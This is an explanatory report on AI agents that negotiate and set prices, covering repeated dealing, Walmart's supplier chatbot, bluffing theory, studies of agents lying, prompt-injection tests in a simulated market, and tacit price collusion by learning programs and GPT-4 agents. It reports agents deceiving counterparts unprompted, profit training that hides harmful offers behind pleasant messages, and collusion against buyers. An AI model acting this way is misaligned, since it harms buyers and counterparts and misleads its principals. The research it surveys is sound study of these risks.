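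The low prices may have made matters worse. With self-interested sellers, the price of the expensive repair settled at around $4 to $6 and that of the cheap one at around $1.50 to $3.80. At prices of $5 and $3, an honest seller would lose $1 on every big problem and make $1 on every small one, for an average gain of zero. A seller with no customers also made zero, so g − o was zero, and no amount of future business could have made honesty pay. Repeat custom can encourage honesty only if honest sellers profit from it, so agents that push every price as low as possible can remove a seller's reason to treat them honestly.

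The sellers' instructions had a stronger effect than their reputations. Sellers told to maximise the combined earnings of both sides rarely cheated, with or without fixed names. But they charged so little that the four together lost $60 over the 16 rounds, which a real business could not keep up.

Stable trading ties did develop in a third experiment. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) set up a market in which 25 agents, running on five different models, hired each other for tasks such as data analysis and document editing. The hiring agent had to pay half of the agreed price and could decide about the other half after inspecting the work. Agents could see each other's past payments. Over 24 rounds, many pairs ended up hiring each other, and the share of trading links that ran both ways was far higher than the about 8 percent expected by chance.

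The researchers interpreted this as agents looking for partners they could trust. It could also reflect the agents' skills, since a data specialist and a coding specialist have reason to hire each other even if neither remembers how the last job went. Agents with a record of paying in full also tended to finish richer (a correlation of 0.44), but rich agents can more easily afford to pay in full.

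Other results from the same market fit the repeated-dealing condition better. The standard version replaced the poorest agent with a copy of the richest every six rounds. When the researchers instead replaced three agents every three rounds, both the quality of the work and the agents' wealth fell sharply. Agents that could not expect to stay long had less reason to invest in good work, although heavy turnover could also do damage in other ways.

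Hiring agents also had difficulty judging work. They recognised excellent work and obvious failures, but what they paid for middling work had little to do with its quality. They underpaid 14 percent of the work that met an objective standard. An honest contractor in that market would sometimes be underpaid for work that had nothing wrong with it, like the good suppliers the grocer drops by mistake.

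When Liu and colleagues let agents see which company's model each counterpart ran on, agents traded much less with other model families, and neither quality nor wealth improved. Knowing a counterpart's model is different from knowing how it has behaved, and the agents seem to have used the model as a reason to exclude strangers.

### When memory works against the loyal partner

An agent can also use its memory to take more from a familiar partner. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) is a test in which an agent runs a simulated online business for a year and buys repeatedly from the same suppliers. Each supplier has a fixed lowest price, and the agent can infer from each deal that this limit is no higher than the price the supplier accepted. It can also use one supplier's low price as an outside option when it bargains with another. The test measures, among other things, how quickly the agent brings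 a supplier's price down towards the limit.

By that measure, an ideal customer returns often and pays less each time until the supplier makes almost nothing. The Haitian market women also learned a lot about their regular customers, but they used some of that knowledge to help each other through shortages. If the desk seller once accepted $42 from a regular customer because she needed cash that week, the customer's agent may treat $42 as the most he should ever pay.

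Something similar may be happening in real supply chains. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that the shipping company Maersk's AI got better prices after more rounds with a particular supplier, with a human expert approving the final agreement. The two sides may have found better trades as the AI learned what the supplier valued, or Maersk may have taken a larger share of the surplus. Either could explain the better prices, so we would also need to know what the supplier earned to tell whether the relationship improved.

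### Prices that wear a relationship down

The grocer in the first example either buys from the grower or leaves forever. Relationships usually deteriorate more gradually than that, and Xie's model allows for it. The state of the relationship is a number called distance, r, which starts at 1. The seller's expected profit on each deal is divided by r, because a buyer who has had bad experiences searches more widely and accepts fewer offers. After each offer, the distance changes to

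1 + ρ(r − 1) + γ × (amount above the buyer's cap).

γ measures how much damage each dollar above the cap does, and ρ measures how much of the old damage remains. An offer below the cap adds no damage.

Suppose an office manager buys a desk from the same seller every month, and his cap is $50. Let γ be 0.1 per dollar and ρ be 0.78, a value Xie uses. If the seller's agent asks for $58, the $8 excess raises the distance from 1 to 1.8, and her expected profit on the next desk falls by 44 percent. If she then respects the cap, the distance falls to 1.62 the following month and 1.49 the month after, so one greedy offer lowers her expected profit for several months.

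The offer does this damage even if the buyer turns it down, because it shows what the seller was willing to try, but only if the buyer can tell who made it. A seller's agent therefore has more reason to avoid such offers when it has a lasting identity, or when its principal judges it on profit over several years. In Xie's calculations, a seller who cares little about the future charges the high price, while a patient seller charges one that more buyers will accept.

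If a firm rewards its pricing agent only for this month's margin, the agent will ignore the cost of losing a customer next year. More data about customers helps such an agent find the highest price each will pay, but gives it no reason to charge less.

The kind of disagreement about value that stopped two agents from trading a desk could also damage a good relationship. If the buyer's agent underestimates what the desk is worth, it sets the cap too low, treats an ordinary price as an attempt to exploit the buyer, and counts that against the seller. Xie's paper is purely theoretical, so nobody yet knows how often that would happen.

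### What an agent can prove

A seller can avoid such disputes by providing evidence that the buyer's agent can check, which Xie calls attestation. This evidence helps only with the claim it covers.

Suppose the desk seller has told her agent never to charge a regular more than $50. A signed copy of that instruction would show what she authorised, but not that the agent obeyed it. Showing that requires evidence that the approved program produced the offer. The buyer may also want to know what information went into the price, such as whether the program used his browsing history. These three pieces of evidence depend on each other. If each covers 90 percent of what the buyer needs to know, together they cover 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, on Xie's measure.

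Even complete evidence of this kind can't show what the desk is worth to the buyer. The seller might prove that her program really did estimate its value to him at $90 and that it followed her rule exactly, as she promised. The estimate would still be wrong if he had no use for a desk that large. The evidence also can't show that the rule was fair. A program that followed the instruction "charge regulars 20 percent more" would pass the same checks.

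Proof that the seller's agent had good reason to value the desk highly may persuade the buyer to accept a higher price, while proof that her agent followed a rule of restraint protects him from being overcharged. If his agent asks for "verification" without saying which kind, it may get only the first, and he may pay more as a result.

Proof can also let both principals relax their mandates. In one of Xie's numerical examples, the goods are worth either 1 or 3 to the buyer. If the buyer can't check the seller's promise, he tells his agent to insist on keeping at least 25 percent of the estimated value, and the seller lets her agent charge as much as it can. Once she can prove that her agent charges less than it could, he requires only 5 percent. Her payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10 before the cost of providing the proof. Xie chose the numbers to show that this can happen, so we can't infer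 from them how common it would be.

Sellers may still provide too little proof, because some of the benefit goes to others. The buyer has less to check, and other sellers gain if buyers become less suspicious of sellers in general. Existing systems cover only part of what a buyer might want to know. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for instance, keeps signed records of what a user intended to buy and what was in the cart. These records help settle whether an agent had permission to buy something, but don't show that the price was reasonable.

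### Walmart's small suppliers

Walmart's use of a chatbot from Pactum is the best-documented case of a large company handing supplier negotiations to software. Most of the figures come from *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Harvard Business Review, 2022). Michael DeWitt, one of its four authors, ran the project at Walmart International, so the figures are largely Walmart's own.

Walmart had more than 100,000 suppliers and could not negotiate properly with all of them. About 20 percent had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because hiring more buyers would have cost more than it saved. In January 2021, Walmart's Canadian business began a three-month trial with suppliers of goods and services for its own use, such as shopping carts and fleet services. It invited about 100 suppliers, and 89 took part.

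Walmart's chatbot bargained with people representing the suppliers. Walmart's buyers had worked out the scenarios in advance and decided which trades were acceptable. Walmart wanted discounts for early payment, or more time to pay. In return, it could offer 30, 60 or 90 days' notice before ending a contract, giving up its right to end it immediately and without a reason. It also offered some suppliers the chance to sell it more. Suppliers could take as long as they liked over each answer.

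Walmart had calculated that the trial would pay for itself if the chatbot closed deals with 20 percent of suppliers. It closed deals with 64 percent, or about 57 of the 89, in 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5 percent on the spending it negotiated and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. After Walmart improved the scripts and expanded to the United States, Chile and South Africa, the closing rate was 68 percent and the average saving 3 percent.

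Many suppliers seem to have liked the system. In interviews after the trial, 83 percent called it easy to use and liked being able to make counteroffers and think at their own pace. But the interviews covered only suppliers who had reached a deal, and the third who hadn't probably had more complaints. Several of those interviewed would have preferred to meet in person, and others found the script wordy or disliked being unable to return to an earlier step. Pactum, the vendor, claims on its website that 90 percent of suppliers called it the easiest negotiation they had ever had, but this is an advertising figure and deserves less weight than the interviews.

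Many of these suppliers probably had little relationship to lose. A company on standard terms that Walmart had never negotiated and could cancel at any moment had little in common with the close contractors of New York's garment trade, and the chatbot may have been its first chance in years to ask for anything.

The notice period may even have strengthened the tie. A supplier whose customer can leave tomorrow has a low δ and little reason to invest in doing the job well. With 90 days' notice, it can count on at least some further business. The garment manufacturer gave his close contractors much longer, nine months, as a favour, but Walmart's suppliers got their notice in writing, in exchange for discounts or later payment.

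However, some of the suppliers had contacts to lose. Walmart's buyers picked suppliers that did enough business with the company to make negotiation worthwhile and that they expected to welcome it, which suggests the buyers already knew something about them. A Thunderbird business school teaching case on Walmart and Maersk mentions difficulties in maintaining supplier relationships and balancing automation with personal contact.

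The question becomes more pressing as companies use the software further up the supply chain. By late 2022, Walmart was using it to negotiate transport rates, purchases of some goods it sells in its stores, and deals with some medium-sized suppliers. According to Revilla and Saenz, Walmart now also lets AI settle the terms for restocking frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. Those suppliers are more likely to have dealt for years with the same Walmart buyer, who could have agreed to an exception when a truck broke down or a crop failed.

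Closing rates and savings can't show whether the software makes such exceptions. That would take records of how often each side helped the other when something went wrong after a deal, how many suppliers stayed, and whether the quality of their work changed. Harvard Business Review gives no such figures. A supplier that accepts a worse price from a chatbot may say nothing at the time, then send its best driver to another customer months later.

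## Bluffing, lying and the manipulation of trusting agents

A supplier that accepts a chatbot's price without saying that it feels badly treated is hiding something, as negotiators often do. Suppose the desk seller would accept $40. Her agent can mislead the buyer in the same way, by not mentioning this limit. It can also misstate the limit by writing, "She can't go below $60," or lie about the goods by calling a veneered desk solid oak. Or it can manipulate the buyer's AI agent, for example with text in the listing that the agent mistakes for an instruction.

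The buyer's defences differ in each case. He expects the seller to hide her limit, and he hides his own. If she misstates it, he will probably never find out. He can discover the veneer by having someone inspect the desk, though perhaps only after he has paid. Good bargaining won't protect him from manipulation, because manipulation interferes with the agent that bargains for him.

### Why misstating a limit pays

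The standard example is a game that the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed in 1983. A buyer and a seller each value a desk at somewhere between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and each knows only their own valuation. Both write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise they don't trade.

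Suppose the desk is worth $80 to the buyer, and the seller honestly asks for what it costs her. If he bids $80, he gets the desk 80 percent of the time and gains $16 on average, counting failed deals as zero. If he pretends the desk is worth only $53 to him and bids that, he gets it 53 percent of the time but pays less, and his average gain rises to about $21.

The seller has the same reason to exaggerate her cost. Suppose both do this, and each allows for what the other is doing. Writing the buyer's value as v and the seller's cost as c, on a scale from 0 to 1, the simplest pair of strategies that neither would want to change alone is

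bid = 2v/3 + 1/12 and asking price = 2c/3 + 1/4.

The bid reaches the asking price only if 2(v − c)/3 is at least 1/6, so v − c must be at least 1/4. In dollars, the desk has to be worth at least $25 more to the buyer than to the seller. A buyer who values it at $80 bids about $62, and a seller whose cost is $60 asks for $65, so they miss a trade that would have gained them a total of $20.

A trade would be worthwhile in half of all such meetings, but these two would trade in only 28 percent. They would miss only the less valuable trades, those with a gap of less than 1/4. Their average gain per meeting would be 9/64, about 84 percent of the 1/6 they would gain if every worthwhile trade took place.

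In this game a bid is the only message, so bidding $62 has much the same effect as claiming that the desk is worth less than it is. In a conversation, the buyer would support the low bid by falsely saying "I can't pay more than $62".

Better rules can't fully solve the problem. Also in 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when neither side can be sure beforehand that a trade is worthwhile, no trading procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade. Their theorem assumes that people can refuse to take part, that they misstate their values whenever doing so benefits them, and that no outsider adds money. In the example above, the most any procedure can achieve is 84 percent.

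More skilful AI negotiators would face the same limit. But the theorem doesn't cover traders who tell the truth even when a lie would get them a better price, as a buyer might with a seller he has dealt with for years. Two such traders could make the $20 trade that the bluffers missed. If only one of them is honest, the other can take most of the gain.

### How often agents lie

Several research teams have counted the lies that negotiating agents tell. They use "lie" to describe a message, without implying anything about what the model intended.

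In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 13 models negotiate a job offer, a licensing deal and the price of a service in exercises adapted from business-school courses. Another model checked each transcript for lies by reading it alongside both sides' private instructions. It counted a statement as a lie if the agent invented a fact or a person, misstated its own limits or alternatives, or misstated a rule. It did not count low offers or vague remarks such as "budget is tight".

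| Model | Lies per 100 messages |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 |
| Grok 3 | 16 |
| Grok 4 | 11 |

Some models lied much more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23 per 100 messages with several issues to 50 with price alone, and o4-mini's rose from 6 to 47. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent haggling only over price has little to argue with except costs, deadlines and rival quotes, which the other side can't check.

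Agents that lied more than their counterparts did slightly better. An agent whose lie rate was one standard deviation higher than its counterpart's got about 1.9 percentage points more of the surplus. The lies may not have caused this, since an agent that lies more may also bargain harder in other ways.

These counts are approximate. Eight models that judged the same transcripts agreed only loosely about what was a lie, and two people who read 96 of them also differed, with a correlation of 0.64 between their counts. The gap between 40 and 11 is still large enough to take seriously, unlike the gap between 34 and 32. The judge also counted a false claim about the agent's own limit the same as an invented boss, although most human negotiators would consider the first an ordinary bluff.

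In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents haggle over groceries to see what they do with private knowledge. In some negotiations, one side knew both reservation prices and the other knew only its own. A judge scored the informed side's honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being helpful even at its own expense, with 2 for keeping quiet without misleading anyone. All five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. They seldom lied outright but regularly misled the other side. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that could have accepted $1.29 for a kilogram of rice called $1.95 a "fair price".

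This did the informed agents little good. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 sellers knew both sides' limits and buyers knew only their own, the buyers got 70 percent of the surplus. The pattern held for every model and in both roles, although economic theory predicts the opposite. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think that the informed agents' claims were not convincing enough to move the price, while the other side's ambitious offers, which contained no claim to dispute, did.

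Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, with rewards only for its share of the surplus made its lying worse. The trained sellers raised prices by 35 to 47 percent of the surplus, depending on the training method, and their honesty scores fell by as much as 0.72. With one method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on average. When the model trained against itself in both roles, the two sides closed fewer deals and gained less in total than before. In one such case, the messages stayed bland and pleasant while the offers went past the other side's limit, so someone reading only the messages would have noticed little.

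Nobody had rewarded these agents for lying, and other studies also found deception without instructions to deceive. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), the deception rate among agents bidding for work was above 84 percent even when their instructions did not mention deception. Permission to deceive increased the density of false claims in GPT-5's bids but did not help agents win. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a simulated game announced their next moves. They broke 44 percent of these announcements without permission to lie and 65 percent with it, though in some cases they may have changed their plans rather than lied.

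A principal who doesn't tell the agent to be honest therefore shouldn't assume that it will be. It is less clear how much a firm ban on deception would help, because these experiments compared agents that were given permission to deceive with agents that weren't.

The effect of instructions also depends on the type of lie. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested leading models in several settings and found that the most manipulative model often differed from one setting to another. Rewards and a permissive user mattered most when agents could mislead people about their own future actions. When agents could distort facts, the difficulty of the deception mattered more. A grower's agent might never lie about the age of her strawberries but still promise a Tuesday delivery she can't make.

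### Agents that trust too easily

A lie does harm only if the other side acts on it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents would act on lies, along with other weaknesses, in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Some agents shopped for customers, and others represented the businesses.

Each customer wanted one to three items from a Mexican restaurant or a contractor, along with one or two features such as outdoor seating. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent could search, exchange messages with businesses, receive proposals and pay. An order with everything the customer had asked for was worth twice the average price of its items, and any other order was worth nothing. The agent therefore had to ask businesses what they offered and choose the cheapest one that had everything.

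When given the three best matches, agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Agents did worse with an ordinary search, though the leading companies' models still did better than picking the cheapest business with the right menu. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' gains fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to do very little reasoning) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results.

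The agents also tended to accept whichever proposal arrived first. Depending on the model and the type of business, they chose the first proposal 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely chose the third. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time. The tendency was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, but even then it chose the third proposal only 13 percent of the time. The order of the search results made little difference to the leading models.

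Taking the first of several offers does the customer no harm if they are equally good, but an agent that pays before the others arrive can't know whether they are. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, and they warn that businesses might invest in speed instead of quality. Favouring the first reply could also harm repeat custom. If a restaurant that has served a customer for years takes ten minutes to reply, his agent might already have paid one he has never used.

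In the manipulation tests, a business put misleading text in its own description. It claimed false awards, invented satisfied customers, spread scare stories about competitors or used one of two forms of prompt injection. The table shows how much of the customers' money went to that business.

| Model | False awards, invented customers and scare stories | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
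| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger form |
| GPT-4o | Some effect | Often attracted every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B | Clear effect, mainly from false awards and invented customers | Often attracted every payment |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every trick in these tests but was among the models most inclined to take the first offer. A business could profit from that tendency without lying, so a filter for dishonest text would not stop it.

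All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well resist crude tricks better. The preference for whatever comes first seems more persistent. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that opening offers still strongly influenced final prices when leading models of that time bargained with copies of themselves. In October 2026, *A Cue's Hidden Price* reported that AI shoppers strongly preferred the first option.

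That study measured each marketing cue by the extra price it could offset. If an agent chose a $33 lamp labelled "bestseller" as often as an identical $30 lamp without the label, the label would be worth $3. The agents responded to some cues and not others, and their responses did not simply match people's. A principal therefore can't predict what will sway his agent from what would sway himself.

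### What could replace shame, faces and gossip

A trader who lies in person may feel ashamed, give himself away or become the subject of gossip. When agents bargain, each of these checks on lying needs a substitute. Some of the original checks were already weaker than people tend to believe.

The nearest substitute for shame is a model's trained reluctance to deceive. Like shame, it can work without anyone watching, but the model's developers control it, and further training can weaken it, as happened with the Qwen agents trained for profit. The principal can still feel ashamed, but only if he learns what his agent wrote. A short report after each deal listing the agent's factual claims would help, because he could no longer profit from a lie without knowing about it.

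Losing the chance to read the seller's face is a smaller loss for the buyer. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of more than 200 studies and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truth about 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The buyer probably loses less than he thinks, and he gains a written record of everything the seller's agent claimed, which is better evidence in a dispute than his memory of a conversation.

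Gossip is harder to replace, because it depends on somebody finding out about the lie. In the *PieArena* experiments, a second judge rated each negotiator's suitability for repeat business from the transcript, without seeing the private instructions. GPT-5.2 was one of the two highest-rated models and Gemini 3 Pro was close behind, though both lied often. A reputation system based only on conversations would therefore recommend some frequent liars. It also needs information about what happened afterwards, such as whether the desk turned out to be oak.

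Agents that remember each other can develop something like a reputation for keeping promises. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), agents with their own programming work to finish bargained repeatedly for time on one shared computer. Agents built on newer models sometimes gave up a better slot to honour an earlier deal, and one wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". These sacrifices suggest a real norm, but they happened only when agents carried memories from one task to the next.

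The same experiment showed how agents can exploit reciprocity. An agent that was about to lose its place in the queue anyway could describe the loss as a concession, which might earn it a favour later, and the other side couldn't easily check the claim.

A money-back guarantee can curb lies about goods as gossip does, and faster. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online market in which buyers discovered a product's quality only after paying. The market fixed the prices, and a seller made $4 on each good product and $6 on each poor one passed off as good. In one version, buyers had only ratings to go by. In another, a seller could also back a claim with an $8 deposit. A buyer who found the claim false could pay $1 to challenge it and receive the deposit.

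A seller who cheats makes $6 if the buyer doesn't challenge the claim and loses $2 if the buyer does. If buyers challenge a fraction q of false claims, a seller who guarantees every false claim makes an average of 6 − 8q dollars on each, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale once q is above one quarter. So the guarantee can deter cheating even if most buyers don't complain.

With ratings alone, about 46 of 357 sales were fakes. With guarantees available, 14 of 462 were, and honest trade became profitable enough that both sellers and buyers gained. The guarantees also worked at the end of the market, when ratings no longer deter cheating. With ratings alone, every seller the researchers questioned planned to cheat once no future sales were at stake.

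The protection was weaker during a price war, when fakes averaged eight with guarantees and about ten without. Lei and colleagues ran each version only five times, with agents based on GPT-4o, and the results depended heavily on the set-up. In the tests that included the price war, sellers could message each other, and fakes stayed below ten on average even without guarantees. The comparison is better evidence that guarantees help than of how much they help.

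A guarantee only works for a claim that somebody can later check. An inspector can tell oak from veneer, but nobody can inspect the lowest price that a seller would have accepted. The attestation that Xie proposes doesn't solve this. The desk seller could tell her agent that her limit is $60, when she would take $40, and then show the buyer a signed copy of the instruction. Delegating would make her bluff more convincing, because the document would be genuine and the agent would be telling the truth as far as it knew.

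Software could also watch for concealment during the talks. Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out Loud*, let a monitor read a car seller's private reasoning and warn the buyer. Buyers walked away more often, but the weaker models among them still accepted bad deals after a warning. Outside an experiment, a seller would have to agree to let the monitor read its reasoning.

### What lawyers may and may not say

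Verification does not settle what an agent should refuse to say even when nobody can catch it. Lawyers are an obvious comparison, since they also bargain for clients against people with opposing interests.

Most US states base their rules for lawyers on a model published by the American Bar Association. Rule 4.1 of that model forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side. The official comment adds that, by convention, estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement don't ordinarily count as statements of material fact. Lawyers have no general duty to volunteer facts that would help the other side, though a half-truth can count as a false statement.

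The line between bluffing and lying can be fine. Under an opinion the association issued in 2006, a lawyer may say that a client doesn't wish to settle for more than $50 even though the client's board has authorised more. But the lawyer may not say that the board has formally rejected any higher figure, which would be a false claim about an event rather than a bluff about what the client wants.

Inventing a rival offer is also not allowed. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had allegedly made up another party's offer to raise the rent. If the desk seller's agent followed these rules, it could write "She wants at least $60", but not "Someone else has offered her $60" unless it was true.

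These rules would permit some of what the judges in the experiments counted as lies, such as false claims about the least an agent would accept, but not invented bosses, budgets or deadlines. They apply less clearly to manipulating the counterpart's AI, because text that makes another program obey is not really a statement of fact to anyone. The association's broader rule against dishonesty and deceit would probably cover such manipulation.

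The main objection to copying these rules is that tolerance of bluffing depends on both sides knowing the convention. When one lawyer tells another that $60 is the lowest her client will take, the other discounts it. A student buying his first desk without an agent may believe it. Some agents may too, since in the grocery experiment the uninformed side tended to trust the informed side's claims more than a critical reader would. An agent could reasonably bluff with professional counterparts and avoid stating false limits to anyone likely to take them literally, though it would first have to work out which kind it was dealing with.

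Enforcement also differs. A lawyer negotiates knowing that she can lose her licence and her living if she lies. Any penalty for a model's lie has to fall on its principal or its developer, because the model has no licence to lose.

### How suspicious an agent should be

The Financial Times story of 19 October 2026 about Anthropic's talks with law firms also covered how agents should treat each other. According to 凤凰网's account, a person familiar with the work said the company was studying what "negotiation norms" models should follow. Colliander adds that Anthropic was considering how suspicious an agent should be of other AI agents without becoming "paranoid".

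Whether a buyer's agent should trust a seller's claim depends partly on how likely the claim is to be true and how much it costs to check. Suppose an oak desk is worth $70 to the buyer and a veneered one $20, and the seller's agent offers a desk for $55 and says it is oak. If the claim is true with probability p, buying without a check gains the buyer 15p − 35(1 − p) dollars on average. Paying $5 for an inspection and buying only if the desk is oak gains him 15p − 5. His agent should therefore buy without a check if p is above about 86 percent, pay for the inspection if p is between about 33 and 86 percent, and decline the offer if p is lower.

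If the inspection costs only $1, it is worth paying for whenever p is between about 7 and 97 percent. Cheap checks make the agent more careful, but they also let it deal with many sellers it would otherwise refuse. An agent's paranoia becomes costly when it can't check anything and must either believe a stranger or walk away.

This reasoning doesn't apply to instructions hidden in a counterpart's messages. However much the buyer's agent trusts the seller, that trust gives it no reason to take orders from her, so it should treat her messages as information to assess and never as commands. Making a model do this reliably is the harder task.

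Counterparts can adapt to any fixed level of suspicion. If agents trust any seller whose claims are true 90 percent of the time, a seller can be honest nine times and cheat on the tenth, saving the lie for the most expensive item. Constant suspicion can also harm good relationships, since a regular supplier who is asked to prove every statement may conclude that ten years of good deliveries have earned no trust.

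### Signed mandates and certificates

Colliander notes that the signed document Anthropic explored would resemble a power of attorney. Besides limiting what an agent may spend, it could include a line such as "You may keep my limit secret, but you may not make false claims about the goods or about other offers". The principal would then have to decide whether the agent may lie before the bargaining began. If he signed permission to deceive, he couldn't blame the software afterwards.

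But as with attestation, a signed mandate alone wouldn't show that the agent had obeyed it, and agents in the experiments above misled counterparts without being asked to. A dishonest principal could also sign an honest-looking mandate and privately give the agent other instructions.

Anthropic's researchers have compared AI negotiators with human representatives. An American stockbroker must look for the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. In their report on Project Swap, the researchers suggested that agents might need a similar certificate and a test of whether they have understood their clients.

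A certificate would be useful if it predicted how an agent behaves in real deals. It may not, because models' rankings for manipulation have been found to change from task to task. An agent that passed an honesty exam about used cars might mislead people about delivery dates, and a model update could make last year's result obsolete. Examiners would have to test each kind of negotiation separately and repeat the tests often. The duty to seek the best price also protects only the client, and gives the broker no reason to care whether the other side was misled.

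### Commitments based on shared values

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents tell each other what they value and bargain on that basis. Earlier proposals for building trust between programs would have them reveal their source code or an exact numerical account of what they want. Few principals would agree to such disclosure, and a numerical account doesn't explain why someone wants something. The paper argues that a statement of values can cover both the results an agent cares about and the norms it will follow in unforeseen situations.

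Suppose the desk seller's agent commits to keeping the trust of her regular customers. If a drawer breaks two weeks after delivery and the contract doesn't mention drawers, the buyer's agent can still predict that the seller will offer a repair, because refusing would break the commitment. The Wisconsin businessmen whom Macaulay interviewed relied on a similar understanding when they left contracts vague. Knowing each other's values can also help the agents find better deals. If the buyer cares about old furniture staying in use, he might prefer a repaired drawer to a new one, and the repair would be cheaper for the seller.

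Edelman and colleagues also want agents to ask whether each party could justify the terms to the other, not only whether each gains. By that test, a seller who charges $69 because she has learned that the buyer needs a desk by tomorrow would need to justify that price to him, even though he gains a dollar.

Claims to have values are easy to fake, since a language model can write a moving statement of principle for any seller, honest or not. The paper lists as an open question how to stop manipulation by agents that falsely claim principled commitments. Sincere statements can also be exploited, because a buyer's agent that learns how much the seller cares about her regulars can tailor a story to get the $50 price.

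Such commitments become believable when an agent has kept them at its own expense and others can see that it did. A seller with 40 recorded repairs that no contract required has given strong evidence of what she values. Someone who opened a shop last week may care just as much about her customers, but a buyer's agent can't yet tell her from a fraud and might reasonably ask for a deposit.

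## Collusion between agents

Collusion is coordination between agents that should compete with or oppose each other, at the expense of a third party or of their own principals. Sellers' agents can collude against buyers by keeping prices high. An agent with a long record of keeping its commitments would also be a reliable partner for a rival shop that suggested neither sell a desk for less than $65, and buyers would pay more as a result. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent can also collude by settling too easily with each other, as a broker who takes a fee from both sides might. Researchers have studied this second kind of collusion much less than collusion between sellers' agents.

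### How prices stay high without an agreement

Suppose two shops sell identical desks that cost them $40 each. Ten buyers a week will pay up to $70, and they choose the cheaper shop or split evenly if the prices match. If the shops competed for only one week, each would want to undercut the other until the price was barely above $40. Economists call this Bertrand competition and the resulting price the competitive level. If both shops charge $70, as a single owner of both would, each makes $150 a week.

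Suppose each shop has an AI agent that sets its price every week and can see what the other shop charges. If one agent cuts its price to $69, its shop gets all ten buyers and makes $290, a gain of $140. The other agent sees the cut and drops to $45 the next week, and the first has to match that to keep its half of the buyers. Each shop then makes $25 a week, $125 less than it made at $70. One week of this would leave the first shop $15 ahead, but two weeks would cost it $250, more than it gained from the cut. If both agents expect the low prices to last that long, they keep their prices at $70. Economists call this tacit collusion, because the agents keep prices high without exchanging messages or promises.

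The same condition, repeated dealing, kept the strawberry grower honest, and fast software strengthens it. If the second agent can respond within an hour, a price cut may win the first agent only one extra buyer before the advantage is gone. This explains why a high price can last, but not how two agents that never talk would arrive at one.

### From simple programs to language models

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs could learn to collude by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for each price it could charge in each situation and raises the scores of prices that turn out well. Each program chose among 15 prices and stored only the two prices from the previous period, so it had 3,375 scores to learn. It began by choosing at random and gradually shifted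 to the price with the highest score. The programs had no information about demand at the start and could not communicate.

The researchers measured profit on a scale from 0 percent, the competitive level, to 100 percent, what a monopolist would make. Pairs of programs reached 70 to 90 percent, depending on how they learned and experimented. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, the figure was 85 percent with two sellers, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

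The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its own price in response, and in most cases the price war ended after five to seven periods. More than 95 percent of the time, the cut lost money for the program that made it. When the researchers made the programs put much less weight on future profit, the gain fell to 16 percent. Both results suggest that retaliation was holding prices up.

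These programs learned too slowly to be of much use to a shop. A typical pair took about 850,000 periods to settle, which is more than 2,300 years if prices change once a day, although prices began to rise much earlier.

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 periods, with 21 runs for each of two prompts. Both prompts instructed the agent to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. The first added that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the second that a lower price usually sells more. The agents could communicate only through their prices and were not told that the rival was a program. Prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts, and under the first, total profits came close to a monopolist's.

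A shopkeeper could easily write that prompt in good faith. He might first ask the model whether it would lead him into a cartel. When the researchers asked ChatGPT this, it said it would not.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because an agent may be bad at setting prices. Fish and colleagues therefore went back to early points in their runs and replaced the agent's notes to itself with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Its next price rose by about 5 percent of a monopolist's mark-up, while a sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about as much. The agents also tended to follow their rival's last price up or down, as the desk shops would. A later version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

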